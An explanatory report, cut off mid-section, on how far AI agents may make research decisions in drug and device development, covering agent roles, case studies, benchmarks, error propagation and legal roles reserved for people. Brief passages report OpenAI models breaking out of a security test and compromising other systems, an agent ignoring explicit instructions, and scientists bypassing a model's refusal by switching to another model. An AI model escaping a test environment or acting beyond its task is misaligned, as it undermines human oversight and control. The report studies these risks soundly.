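# How far AI agents may make research and development decisions in regulated drug and device development

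## What counts as a decision by an AI agent in drug and device development?

Drug and device development turns a laboratory idea into a medical product that a regulator allows on the market. A medicine takes well over ten years to go from molecule to marketable treatment, according to EUPATI's *Step 5*, part of a European patient-education guide. Along the way, a company has to choose which molecule to pursue, which patients to enrol and which data to trust. Seal, Huynh and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* that people still make the complex choices largely without automation, and count repeated planning meetings, presentations and deliberation among the main bottlenecks.

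Companies have begun to give some of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results to pursue a goal that people set. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Whether an agent makes a decision depends on what choices the work involves and who would otherwise make them.

Several parties share the decisions. The sponsor is the company or person that takes legal responsibility for a clinical investigation. An investigator, usually a doctor, runs the trial at one hospital or clinic and looks after the participants there. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) examines the trial plan on the participants' behalf and must approve it before anyone enrols. A contract research organisation (CRO) carries out part of the sponsor's research or trial duties, and a contract manufacturer makes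 the product or its components. The regulator, which in the US is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether trials may start and whether products may go on sale. In the EU, national authorities authorise drug trials, the European Commission approves most new medicines on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, and independent organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices.

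### A drug's path

FDA's *For Patients* pages list the same five steps for drugs and devices (laboratory research, preclinical research, clinical research, FDA review and safety monitoring after launch), but the work within these steps differs a good deal between the two.

A drug programme starts with a target, typically a protein that researchers believe drives a disease. Choosing the target commits years of laboratory budget, long before anyone knows whether the idea works in people. Chemists then look for molecules that act on the target and improve them through repeated rounds of design, synthesis and testing. The company then picks a lead candidate, and often a backup, as RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* describes. This choice means the other compounds get little further money.

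Researchers test the lead compound for safety in rodents, dogs or primates, and in the laboratory. One laboratory test checks whether it blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, because blocking hERG predicts cardiac side effects. The decision at this stage is whether a worrying result should stop the compound, lead to another study, or only lower the first human dose. The rules on what may count as evidence are changing. On 21 September 2026, FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", so that human cells, organs-on-chips and computer models can supply safety data where they are suitable (FDA, 2026). FDA did not change its evidentiary standards, and it will withdraw the rule if it receives significant adverse comments. If the rule stands, software will have a clearer route to producing some of the evidence needed to test a drug in people.

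Before the first US trial, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug (IND) application. According to FDA's *Step 3* page on clinical research, it contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the trial protocols and any earlier human data. FDA has 30 days to review the application and can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Allowing the trial to proceed is the decision that first exposes people to the drug. A pilot programme that opened in September 2026 lets sponsors prepare the application with outside institutions, including CROs, and submit it in pieces. FDA still decides whether the trial may proceed, as National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* notes.

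Trials then run in phases. Phase 1 tests dose and short-term side effects in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients to test whether the drug works, and 25 to 30% of drugs get through. Together, these FDA figures imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs entering Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The sponsor's choice to start Phase 3, at a particular dose and with a particular measure of success, is probably the most expensive one in the programme, since a single pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*.

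That choice has also become harder to correct, because a sponsor that runs only one trial has no second trial to expose a bad design decision in the first. In February 2026 FDA made one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence its default basis for approval, after decades of generally looking for two trials. A drug that does nothing would produce a false positive in one trial about 250 times in 10,000, and in both of two trials about six times, according to Mondaq. FDA's leaders argue that evidence on how a drug works now provides much of the assurance that a second trial would, and the agency can still ask for one. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Will Now Default to One Clinical Trial for Drug Applications* (2026), counters that he has worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and less well in a second.

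Once the results are in, the sponsor decides whether to file a marketing application and which analyses will support it. FDA may ask for more studies, and the University of Florida's *Drug Development Overview* notes that the developer can then choose to give up. During manufacture, the manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject every batch. Because no trial reveals everything about a drug's safety, people continue to decide after launch whether a reported harm probably came from the drug.

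### A device's path

The regulatory path for a device depends on its risk. US law sorts devices into Class I (such as oxygen masks), Class II, and Class III (such as implanted defibrillators), with more regulatory control for each higher class.

Engineers begin with design inputs, the written requirements for what the device must do and how safely. Suppose the team building an infusion pump requires eight hours of battery life. Later battery tests will measure the pump against that number, so if it was poorly chosen, the pump can pass them all and still run out of power during a night shift. In verification, engineers check whether the design meets the written requirements, and somebody has to decide how many units to test and what counts as a pass. In validation, they check whether the device meets its users' needs, which means deciding whose use is representative. A pump that experienced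 intensive-care nurses handle well may still confuse a patient at home. The US National Institutes of Health's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Therapeutic Devices* (2024) warns developers that their regulatory strategy may also affect early prototypes and the kinds of testing they do.

The next decision is whether to study the device in patients. An investigational device exemption allows a developer to use an unapproved device in a study to collect clinical data. Medical Economics (2026) notes that many devices, unlike drugs, reach the market with little or no clinical data.

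Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, in which the applicant shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The key decision is which existing device to compare it with. If the comparison fails, the new device is placed in Class III, according to FDA's *Step 3* page on device approval, although novel devices of low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence for that specific device, and the applicant cannot use data from another. A 510(k) programme, by contrast, can reach the market largely on comparisons, bench tests and documents, which an agent can draft.

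### Good-practice rules

Much of this work falls under GxP, the family of good-practice rules: GLP for laboratories, GCP for clinical trials, GMP for manufacturing and GVP for drug safety monitoring. GLP, for example, sets minimum requirements for study conduct, personnel, facilities, equipment and written protocols, according to FDA's *Step 2* page on preclinical research. The rule sets differ in content, but all are meant to let an outsider reconstruct who did what and under which procedure. Device makers work under quality-system rules with a similar purpose.

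NIH notes that discovery-phase studies of how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound generally do not follow GLP. Choosing a target and picking a lead thus happen mostly outside GxP rules, which makes them easy places to try out an agent. But a lead that an agent helped to pick then goes on to regulated toxicology studies and human trials.

### What an agent is, and four roles it can play

A language model by itself only produces text. Seal and colleagues describe four sorts of tool that turn it into an agent. Perception tools fetch data from chemical and biological databases, computation tools run predictions and analyses, action tools operate things such as laboratory robots, and memory tools keep results for later use. The paper presents systems from firms that employ many of its authors, so its claims about speed call for more caution than its account of how the systems are built.

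Such an agent is a development tool. If it drafts the test plan for a heart monitor, no patient ever uses it, and the company generally doesn't need a regulator's clearance to start using it. An algorithm inside the monitor that reads the patient's heart rhythm is part of the product and goes through device review with it. Decision authority in research and development concerns the tool. AI tools are already common in this work. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, though few of those can have involved agents as defined here.

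FDA's definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Finer distinctions help in judging how much authority an agent should have, as the choice of trial sites shows. Site choice matters because "the majority of studies don't enroll on time", according to a Recursion executive quoted in *Recursion says its Norstella-backed real-time simulation can expand trial eligibility* (Buntz, 2026). Sponsors and CROs already use predictive models to pick promising regions and sites, according to TechTarget's *5 emerging AI/ML trends in clinical research*, which draws on an industry vendor's report. Suppose a sponsor needs 40 hospitals for a Phase 3 trial and has 200 candidates.

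An agent that *informs* collects each hospital's recruitment record, its number of eligible patients and the competing trials there, and the study team chooses. An agent that *recommends* ranks the 200 hospitals and proposes 40 with reasons, but no hospital is contacted until the study lead approves. An agent that *decides subject to a veto* picks the 40 and tells the study lead that invitations will go out on Friday unless she objects. An agent that *decides and executes* picks the hospitals, sends the invitations and starts the contracts, and may later drop hospitals that recruit poorly.

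If the agent only informs or recommends, work stops until the study lead acts, whereas if she has a veto, the agent opens 40 sites unless she objects. Decision authority is the power to settle a question so that work proceeds on the answer without anyone else's approval. By that definition, an agent subject to a veto already has authority, limited only if someone has the time and knowledge to object before Friday. How much authority to grant for each task is a separate question. An agent can also have different roles within one workflow. One that only recommends hospitals may well have decided which databases to search and which years of recruitment data to count, and acted on those decisions.

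### Deciding without authority

There are at least three ways an agent can settle a question that nobody asked it to settle.

An AI agent can make decisions by filtering what people see. Seal and colleagues describe a system from the firm Augmented Nature that searched for existing drugs that might treat spinal muscular atrophy. Several agents gathered genes, proteins and compounds, and then a safety agent removed compounds with unpromising toxicity profiles before the shortlist came out. In the published design, people can interact with the supervising agent and with a "medicinal chemist" agent at the end, and the safety agent sits between the two. A chemist who picks from the shortlist chooses only among the remaining compounds, because the safety agent has in effect rejected the others. If it wrongly flagged a useful drug as toxic, the chemist would have little chance of noticing, since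 a missing entry is far harder to spot than a bad one.

An agent that formally only recommends can also influence a decision by setting the default. If the study lead opens a screen with 40 hospitals already selected, accepting them takes one click, while changing one takes time and possibly an explanation. People already tend to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors, which researchers call automation bias.

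Finally, an agent's intermediate results can become inputs to later steps. Convexia's system, also in Seal and colleagues, stores its evidence on drug candidates in a central database so that later modules need not collect the data again. Those modules assess the science, the market and the trial risks, and their output supports go/no-go decisions. Sharing the data saves work, but one wrong entry can reach every module. In clinical trials, *Medable's Digital Data Flow Agent focuses on protocol translation* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that converts a trial protocol into structured data, so that changes carry through to connected documents and systems. In this seemingly clerical task, the agent could misread the window for a follow-up visit and pass the wrong one to those documents and systems without anyone having chosen it.

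Agents can be designed to reduce the problem by showing the choices they come across. A system from Misogi Labs, another of the firms in the paper, compared published measurements of how strongly the cancer drug acalabrutinib blocks TEC, an enzyme it is not meant to hit. The system flagged that the figures differed by a factor of 13 and showed all the values with their test conditions. If it had passed on a single number, it would have largely settled whether the drug looked selective. Convexia's system likewise flags disagreement between its prediction methods and may suggest an experiment. Both examples are the firms' own accounts.

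It seems sensible to say that an agent has made a decision whenever later work relies on its answer and no person has settled the same question, whatever the workflow calls that step. This definition excludes a spreadsheet formula, which does the same thing each time, because whoever approved the formula settled the question in advance. An agent picks its own steps and may pick different ones tomorrow, so approving the agent does not mean approving each choice it makes.

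### Reliability, law and responsibility

Calling something a decision doesn't settle whether the agent should make it. That depends partly on how well the agent performs, which can be measured by whether the hospitals it picks recruit better than those a study team would have picked, and by how bad its worst picks are. It also depends on the law, which may require a named person to make or approve a decision however well the software performs. Responsibility is a separate question. For example, a CRO might run the site-selection agent on the sponsor's behalf, and one of the 40 hospitals it picked might turn out to have invented its patients. Someone has to answer for choosing that hospital, and knowing that the agent is accurate on average and legal to use doesn't determine who.

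## What can agents do in this work today, and where do they go wrong?

AI agents can search the scientific literature, analyse large biomedical datasets, propose drug targets and plan laboratory experiments. The best-documented agents work in early drug discovery, where GxP rules mostly don't apply and a bad proposal usually wastes money before it can harm anyone. Some of their proposals have held up in laboratory tests. But agents also make mistakes that are easy to miss, and often continue from a wrong intermediate result as if it were right.

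### A simulated drug company

Stanford's Virtual Biotech is a team of AI agents that copies the structure of a drug company's research organisation. The journal *Science* published the work on 17 September 2026, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*

Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* page describes a system in which a user first works out the scope of a question with an agent acting as chief scientific officer. That agent assigns parts of the question to specialist agents in fields such as genetics and clinical data, then combines their results. A reviewer agent examines the methods and claims and can prompt further analysis where the evidence is incomplete. The user therefore chooses the question and reads the report, while the agents make many smaller decisions in between, such as which analysis to run on which data.

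In the main test, the agents looked for what the targets of successful drugs have in common. Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Biotech*, report that the agents analysed 55,984 clinical trials, and that more than 37,000 "clinical-trialist" agents turned trial outcomes into structured data. Business Today reports that the researchers assigned individual agents to specific trials. If each agent took one trial, about 19,000 trials had no agent of their own. The work took less than a week, and the Stanford researchers estimate that human teams would need years.

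The agents found that drugs whose targets were active mainly in one type of cell were 40% more likely to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market, and had 32% lower adverse event rates. A plausible reason is that these drugs have fewer places to cause harm. But if six or seven of every hundred drugs normally reach the market, nine or ten would do so with this advantage, so a company that picked targets this way would still see most of its drugs fail.

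The percentages are also associations in past data, and something else could explain them. For example, companies may choose cell-specific targets more often in diseases where trials tend to succeed anyway. Business Today reports that the pattern appeared across cancer, brain, heart, kidney and lung conditions, which makes that explanation less likely without ruling it out. The agents may also have misread some trials. An error rate of 2% in the recorded outcomes would mean more than 1,100 wrong entries. Random mistakes would mostly make the pattern harder to see, but a consistent mistake, such as counting every trial that ran out of money as a failed drug, could distort it.

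The agents also assessed B7-H3, a protein associated with lung cancer, using only information from before January 2025. They proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, in which an antibody carries a toxic drug to cells with the protein. According to Business Today, an established drug company independently developed the same broad strategy in August 2025 and then received FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which the Stanford team describes as independent validation. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* identifies the company as Merck and reports that it "independently arrived at the same discovery" months after the agents.

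The dates don't support that account. Daiichi Sankyo began testing a B7-H3 antibody-drug conjugate, ifinatamab deruxtecan, in patients in 2019, and Merck bought into the programme in October 2023. The strategy was public well before the cut-off, so agents with access to clinical trial data could have come across it. Zhang and colleagues also write that the system identified "differentiation opportunities", meaning ways to stand out from rival products, which implies that there were rivals. The agents did arrive at a plan that experienced drug developers also considered worth pursuing, which is a useful result but a much weaker one than predicting a strategy that nobody had yet tried.

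In a third exercise, the agents examined a failed trial of the drug vixarelimab in ulcerative colitis and suggested possible reasons for the failure. Stanford describes all of these outputs as hypotheses that need further testing. The team now plans laboratory tests of other targets from the system.

### Proposals that reached the laboratory

Two other systems, Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, have some laboratory results behind them. Papers on both appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

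Robin, an AI system built by Ali Essam Ghareeb, Benjamin Chang and colleagues from the research lab FutureHouse and two universities, looks for new uses for existing drugs. People only named the disease and ran the experiments Robin proposed, according to deeplearning.ai's *Put the Lab in the Loop*. Experiments on isolated human cells supported its proposals. A laboratory that runs whatever Robin suggests lets it choose the drugs. That is fairly harmless with cells in a dish but would be much harder to accept if the next experiment involved patients.

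A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal. Some of its agents generate hypotheses, and a "reflection" agent criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A "ranking" agent then runs a tournament with chess-style ratings, and another agent tries to improve the leading ideas, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. The system proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, several of which selectively killed leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. It also proposed an explanation for how antibiotic-resistance genes spread, which matched unpublished laboratory findings, according to McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops*. This match is better evidence than the B7-H3 one because the agents could not have looked up the answer itself. A tournament win is weaker evidence because it shows only that the system rated an idea highly, and laboratory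 tests are still needed to establish whether the idea is true.

In an October 2026 chemistry project, Google and the firm Molecule.one combined the Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's AI platform, Maria, and a robotic laboratory. They wanted a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks, which would be useful for making drugs. The system took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, and chemists checked and adjusted the plan, according to РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*.

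UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the first round of 384 experiments failed because nearly all of them combined two incompatible ingredients, which neither the chemists nor the AI had spotted beforehand. One experiment happened to leave out the problem ingredient, and it worked. The chemists and the AI then planned a new series, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and by November they had a reaction that worked with a broad range of starting compounds. РБК-Україна adds that the AI had also invented facts when it read scientific papers, and that the researchers think it is too early to give AI full control of experiments. Both articles rely on the developers' account, which is candid and suggests that the project succeeded largely because people could investigate a failure and try again cheaply.

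The US firm Exin Therapeutics claims that an AI agent chose a gene therapy and injected it into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy, according to ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* (2026). The scientists first picked a model from Anthropic, which refused because the procedure might harm the animal, so they switched to another. If the account is accurate, it suggests that a model's refusal offers limited protection, since users can replace the model.

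### Agents inside companies

AstraZeneca uses an agent system called ChatInvent in its drug discovery pipeline to help design molecules and plan how to make them. The system began as a single proof-of-concept agent and has since been extended. Published examples of this kind of everyday use are rare. ChatInvent is good evidence that a large drug company finds such agents practical, but weaker evidence that the resulting molecules are better, because showing that would require a comparison with similar projects that didn't use it.

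Most other companies' claims deserve more caution. Seal and colleagues include an account of Kiin Bio's "Virtual Scientists", which divide up tasks such as literature review and molecular design and share a memory. *Agentic orchestration of drug discovery ML tools under partial observability*, by Masarone, Beckwith and colleagues, describes an agent at Ignota Labs that coordinates tools that look for the cause of a failed drug's toxicity, in the hope of fixing the drug and returning it to the clinic. Both descriptions come from the companies that built the systems.

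Agents have also begun to appear in work closer to trials. McKinsey's *Agentic AI* describes a system that the consultancy built with a large pharmaceutical client to draft clinical study reports, which set out a trial's methods and results. The agents plan which data to extract, run analyses and write drafts with little input from users. McKinsey says agents can also draft trial protocols, submission dossiers and safety reports. It presents this as help with repetitive writing, but an agent that plans the extraction and runs the analyses also chooses which numbers appear in the report.

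The Mayo Clinic has used an agent framework for virtual trials, which compare treatments using existing patient records instead of enrolling new patients. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) describes how a study plan leaves many questions open when it is applied to real hospital data. For example, if the plan includes patients "who started treatment within 30 days of diagnosis", someone must decide which hospital record gives the date of diagnosis and whether a prescription counts as starting treatment. The framework keeps such choices consistent across stages, and at Mayo it helped investigators review the choice of patients and the analysis of outcomes. Writing the choices down also makes it much easier for a reviewer to disagree with them than if they were buried in code.

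It is harder to know how common any of this is. AINGENS's *From Wrong Answers to Wrong Actions* (2026) cites an Nvidia survey in which 47% of healthcare and life sciences organisations were "using or assessing" AI agents. The main uses reported by drug and biotechnology companies were literature review and data analysis. The 47% combines organisations that rely on agents with those only trying them out. Nvidia sells AI chips and AINGENS sells AI software, so both have a commercial interest in the adoption of agents.

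### What benchmarks measure

MedChemBench scores AI systems on 99 problems from medicinal chemistry research. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% overall but did much worse at choosing compounds, the task closest to a real decision. It got about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties, compared with 95.4% for reconstructing molecules, as Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports.

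OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have seen the published sources used for the test during training, and that each answer was a single attempt without tools or new experiments. MedChemBench therefore measures a model's knowledge and reasoning, but an agent must also find the right data, run the right tool and notice when something has gone wrong.

Another benchmark, *TxBench-PP*, tests agents on preclinical pharmacology, the study of what a compound does before human trials. Le, Ramasamy and colleagues at LatchBio, a company in the field, read 1,834 failed runs by hand and found that the agents usually inspected the data and ran plausible analyses but drew the wrong conclusion. Among failures with an identifiable scientific error, 71% came from a poor choice of method or a badly set cutoff.

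In one task, for example, models had to say which enzymes a compound binds strongly. They listed all 33 enzymes with any signal, although the data supported only 8. A company that trusted the longer list might spend money following up 25 weak leads, or drop a good compound because it seemed to hit too many enzymes. In another task from *TxBench-PP*, the agent analysed the wrong set of measurements from an experiment. The calculations would have looked correct in both cases. An experienced scientist might well notice the errors, but only by asking whether the analysis suited the question, which takes much more work than checking the arithmetic.

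The same gap between competent steps and sound judgement appears in chemistry. *Crucible* (2026) tests agents across the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing molecules. On 1,005 of its 1,078 tasks, at least one answer from the 14 models fell short of full marks. This count treats partly correct answers as failures, so it exaggerates how badly the agents did. In the design stage, they most often proposed a molecule that didn't bind its target as required. In the analysis stage, they most often found the right chemical formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. The wrong isomer can behave quite differently in the body, but a reviewer who checked only the formula would approve it.

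Agents are also poor at learning from their own results. In *SMDD-Bench* (2026), which tests drug design under a limited budget, models kept trying variants of structures that the rules had already excluded, and sometimes proposed the same failed molecule again. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes another study in which agents ignored their own experimental evidence in common chemistry scenarios. This is a particular concern for plans to let an agent run a long series of experiments, because such plans depend on each result improving the next choice.

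An agent's score also depends on its instructions and the software around its model. Akyürek, Tu and colleagues at Scale AI, working with the firm Phylo, tested agents on early discovery work in *Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?* (2026). The results depended heavily on whether the agent received an expert's list of steps and tools to follow. The surrounding software, called the harness, controls how long an agent keeps working and what it does after a problem. Switching the harness raised some agents' scores by as much as 17 points, according to Scale AI. A company therefore can't assume that a published score applies to its own agent, even if the model is the same. It would need to test its own setup, and probably retest it whenever the harness changes.

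### How a small mistake spreads

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026; first published by PharmaVoice) describes a chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary (liver or bile duct) side effect. The agent made a small error and kept going. Mukherjee asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

If an agent looks up the wrong molecule and the database correctly reports no liver problems for that molecule, the agent might leave out a liver test for the intended compound, rank it above a safer rival and describe it as clean in a summary. Each later step would follow reasonably from the one before, and a person who read only the summary would have no particular reason to check the original search.

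*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured this effect by changing one detail in an agent's first tool call, leaving a valid request for the wrong thing. The share of tasks that ended in error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that agents had got right without the change, 286 went wrong with it. In more than half of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct detail. Agents recovered in many other cases, so a bad first step doesn't always ruin the result. But the error rate was above 50% even without the change, which makes it hard to recommend these agents for unsupervised work.

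Agents seem more likely to notice a wrong value when they have something to compare it with. They can often tell that a sum looks wrong, but not that the energy given for an unfamiliar molecule does. In chemistry tasks from *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), agents used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether it was used. They reran a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718 cases, and when the first lookup was faulty, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% for every model. On simple arithmetic, though, three of the models reran a faulty calculation between 41% and 70% of the time.

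Agents were better at rejecting a wrong molecule from a search. The four models that searched regularly used a wrong molecule in only 10% to 21% of cases, perhaps because a molecule's structure gives a model more to check. A company that tests an agent on easy problems could therefore overestimate how carefully the agent checks its work, since the lookups that most need checking are often the ones it has no way to check.

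Clinical data analysis has the same problem. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, researchers gave an agent an eye-disease dataset and compared its work with a complete reference analysis. The agent wrote good statistical plans, but some of its code included the wrong patients or mishandled patients whose follow-up ended before the event of interest. The faulty code still ran without error messages and produced believable results. More detailed instructions fixed the choice of patients but led to other errors, and the agent sometimes ignored an explicit instruction to leave out certain variables.

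This matters for trials, where people often approve the analysis plan before the data arrive. Approving an agent's plan would be a poor substitute for checking its code against a known result. A team could, for example, run the code on a small invented dataset whose answer it has already worked out by hand.

Errors that stop the work are easier to deal with. *MADDIE* (2026) describes a drug discovery system in which the coordinating agent couldn't find the files that another agent had produced. It called a third agent more than ten times before having the missing work redone. This wasted time, but the problem was obvious from the log and the system recovered. Obvious tool failures can also be very common. *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* (Demirhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agents on a medical benchmark, reports 342,515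 tool calls that failed because required information was missing.

Companies should be careful about treating an agent's recovery from operational errors as proof of reliability. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which follows an agent through medicinal chemistry projects, counts an operational error when a tool call visibly fails, such as when a service is down or the input is malformed. A lookup that succeeds but returns data for the wrong molecule would not count, so an agent could recover from every recorded error and still give wrong answers.

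Agents can also act outside their task. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled security test and compromised other systems, according to AINGENS.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Even a reliable agent can have trouble with long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, compared with 36% for one that is 95% reliable.

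A task can realistically take an agent 20 steps. One model in *Crucible* averaged about 15 tool calls per task. An agent preparing the battery test report for an infusion pump might have to find the current requirement, open the right test files, match each file to a pump, convert units, exclude invalid runs and fill in dozens of table entries. To complete 20 such steps without error 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

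| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

The simple model is too pessimistic when errors are fixed along the way. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a check after every step finds and fixes four out of five errors. The error rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a flawless 20-step run rises from 36% to 82%. If the check fixes only one error in five, the chance rises only to 44%, so the benefit depends heavily on how many errors the check catches. The model is also too pessimistic if some errors are harmless, such as a misspelt file name that nobody uses again.

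Errors aren't independent either. In tests of step-by-step reasoning, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The chance of a flawless run depends only on the first rate. If that rate stayed constant, about 53% of 20-step runs would have no errors. The higher rate affects runs that have already gone wrong, so those runs will tend to contain several errors. A reviewer who finds one mistake in an agent's work should therefore check the later steps especially carefully, because fixing it may not be enough.

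In a case study from *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a conventional agent had to predict the product of a reaction and then calculate the product's properties. Its prediction was unreliable and the later calculations gave inconsistent results, but the agent repeated the calculations instead of revising its prediction. A different type of language model, which can revise earlier parts of its output, corrected the error. This is a single example from researchers making the case for the second type of model. Still, inconsistent results are a useful warning sign, and a company could require its agents to stop when they appear. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, lists failure to escalate uncertainty as a planning error to test for.

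### When agents share the same mistake

A common way to deal with unreliable agents is to use several of them. They can answer the same question and vote, or one can review another's work, as in the Virtual Biotech and Co-Scientist. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose three agents each give the right answer 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 97% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, it is right only 90% of the time, so the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy. They may even do harm, because people are likely to trust three matching answers more than one.

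Agents that run on the same model can fail together for several reasons. They share training data, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. They often use the same databases and tools as well. Instructing one agent to act as a "scientific reviewer" can help it notice a missing control or an unsupported claim, but the underlying model still has the same knowledge. If the Virtual Biotech's trial-reading agents all run on one model and that model misunderstands a certain type of trial record, thousands of agents could repeat the mistake, and it would not average out.

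Using different models helps, though not always. *COMED* (2026) describes a system that combines several language models, and a medical question that all eight of its reasoning paths first got wrong. The models had to explain how a patient's drug worked, and they assumed it was sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C treatment, so a vote would have been unanimous for the wrong answer. The system then gave the models a short summary of the blood results, which pointed to the destruction of red blood cells, a known effect of another hepatitis C drug, ribavirin. The models then changed their answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often models make the same mistake, but it suggests that sharing relevant evidence can help where counting votes would not.

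A good check should therefore draw on something that the first agent didn't use. For a side effect, this might be a second database, searched by the molecule's structure instead of its name. For a calculation, it might be ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. Laboratory experiments are slower and more expensive, but their results don't depend on any model's output, and only an experiment revealed the incompatible ingredients in the Google and Molecule.one project. The chemists who adjusted the project's plan had also missed the problem, so adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check.

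## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

The law reserves very few decisions for people while a product is an idea, and many more once it could hurt someone. A company may let an agent choose a drug target without anyone's approval, but it may not make an agent the director of a regulated toxicology study, give it a vote on an ethics committee or let it certify a batch of medicine for the EU market. For many other decisions, some of them very expensive, the law holds the company responsible but doesn't specify who must decide.

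Legislators and regulators wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, so whether an agent may make a decision often depends on the exact wording. A rule that requires an "individual" or a "natural person" excludes software, and a rule that requires a degree or work experience does too in practice. If a rule requires a signature, whether an agent can meet it depends on who can legally sign. If a rule requires only that the sponsor or manufacturer do something, the company can generally use an agent, but it is at fault if the result is wrong.

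### Discovery

Drug law doesn't specify who must choose a target, design molecules or pick a lead. This work mostly falls outside the good laboratory practice (GLP) rules. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 58 GLP guide* explains that these rules cover safety studies meant to support an application to FDA, and 21 CFR 58.3 expressly excludes basic exploratory studies. A company doesn't break drug law if its agent drops a promising compound at this stage, though it may lose a lot of money.

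Animal experiments are the main exception. EU Directive 2010/63/EU requires a public authority to authorise each project in advance, and the people who design the procedures must have instruction in a relevant scientific discipline. Exin Therapeutics says an agent carried out an experiment on a mouse. In the EU, an agent could propose an experiment like that, but a trained person would have to take responsibility for the design. In the US, regulations under the Animal Welfare Act require approval from a committee that includes a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution, but the act doesn't cover mice and rats bred for research.

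### Safety studies

The first role on a drug's path that the law clearly reserves for a person is the study director, who runs a good laboratory practice (GLP) safety study. FDA's comparison of US and international GLP rules, *Organization & Personnel*, quotes 21 CFR 58.33, which requires the director to be "a scientist or other professional of appropriate education, training, and experience". The director has overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study and for interpreting, analyzing and reporting its results. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Study Director (associated with GLP study)*, which cites the same regulation, calls the director "the individual responsible".

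The rules therefore require the study director to be a qualified human, who must sign the study protocol and the final report (21 CFR 58.120 and 58.185). Under the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, signing the report means accepting responsibility for the validity of the data.

If an agent analyses a rat study and concludes that the drug didn't cause the changes in the animals' livers, it may draft that conclusion, but the study director must adopt it as their own interpretation. The regulation doesn't specify how much of the analysis the director has to repeat. A director who signed without looking at the liver data would meet the signature requirement but neglect the duty to interpret the results.

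FDA also requires a quality assurance unit that is "entirely separate from and independent of the personnel" who run the study. The unit inspects the work, checks that the final report reflects the raw data and signs a statement about its inspections. Because the rule refers to personnel, its wording doesn't stop a company from using the same agent to analyse the data and check the report. Doing so would defeat the purpose of a separate unit, since the agent could easily make the same mistake twice.

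The sponsor decides whether a worrying result should stop development of the compound, and no rule specifies who must make that decision. But under 21 CFR 312.23, the sponsor or its authorised representative must sign the investigational new drug (IND) application, which must name the people responsible for monitoring the trial and evaluating safety information.

### Clinical trials

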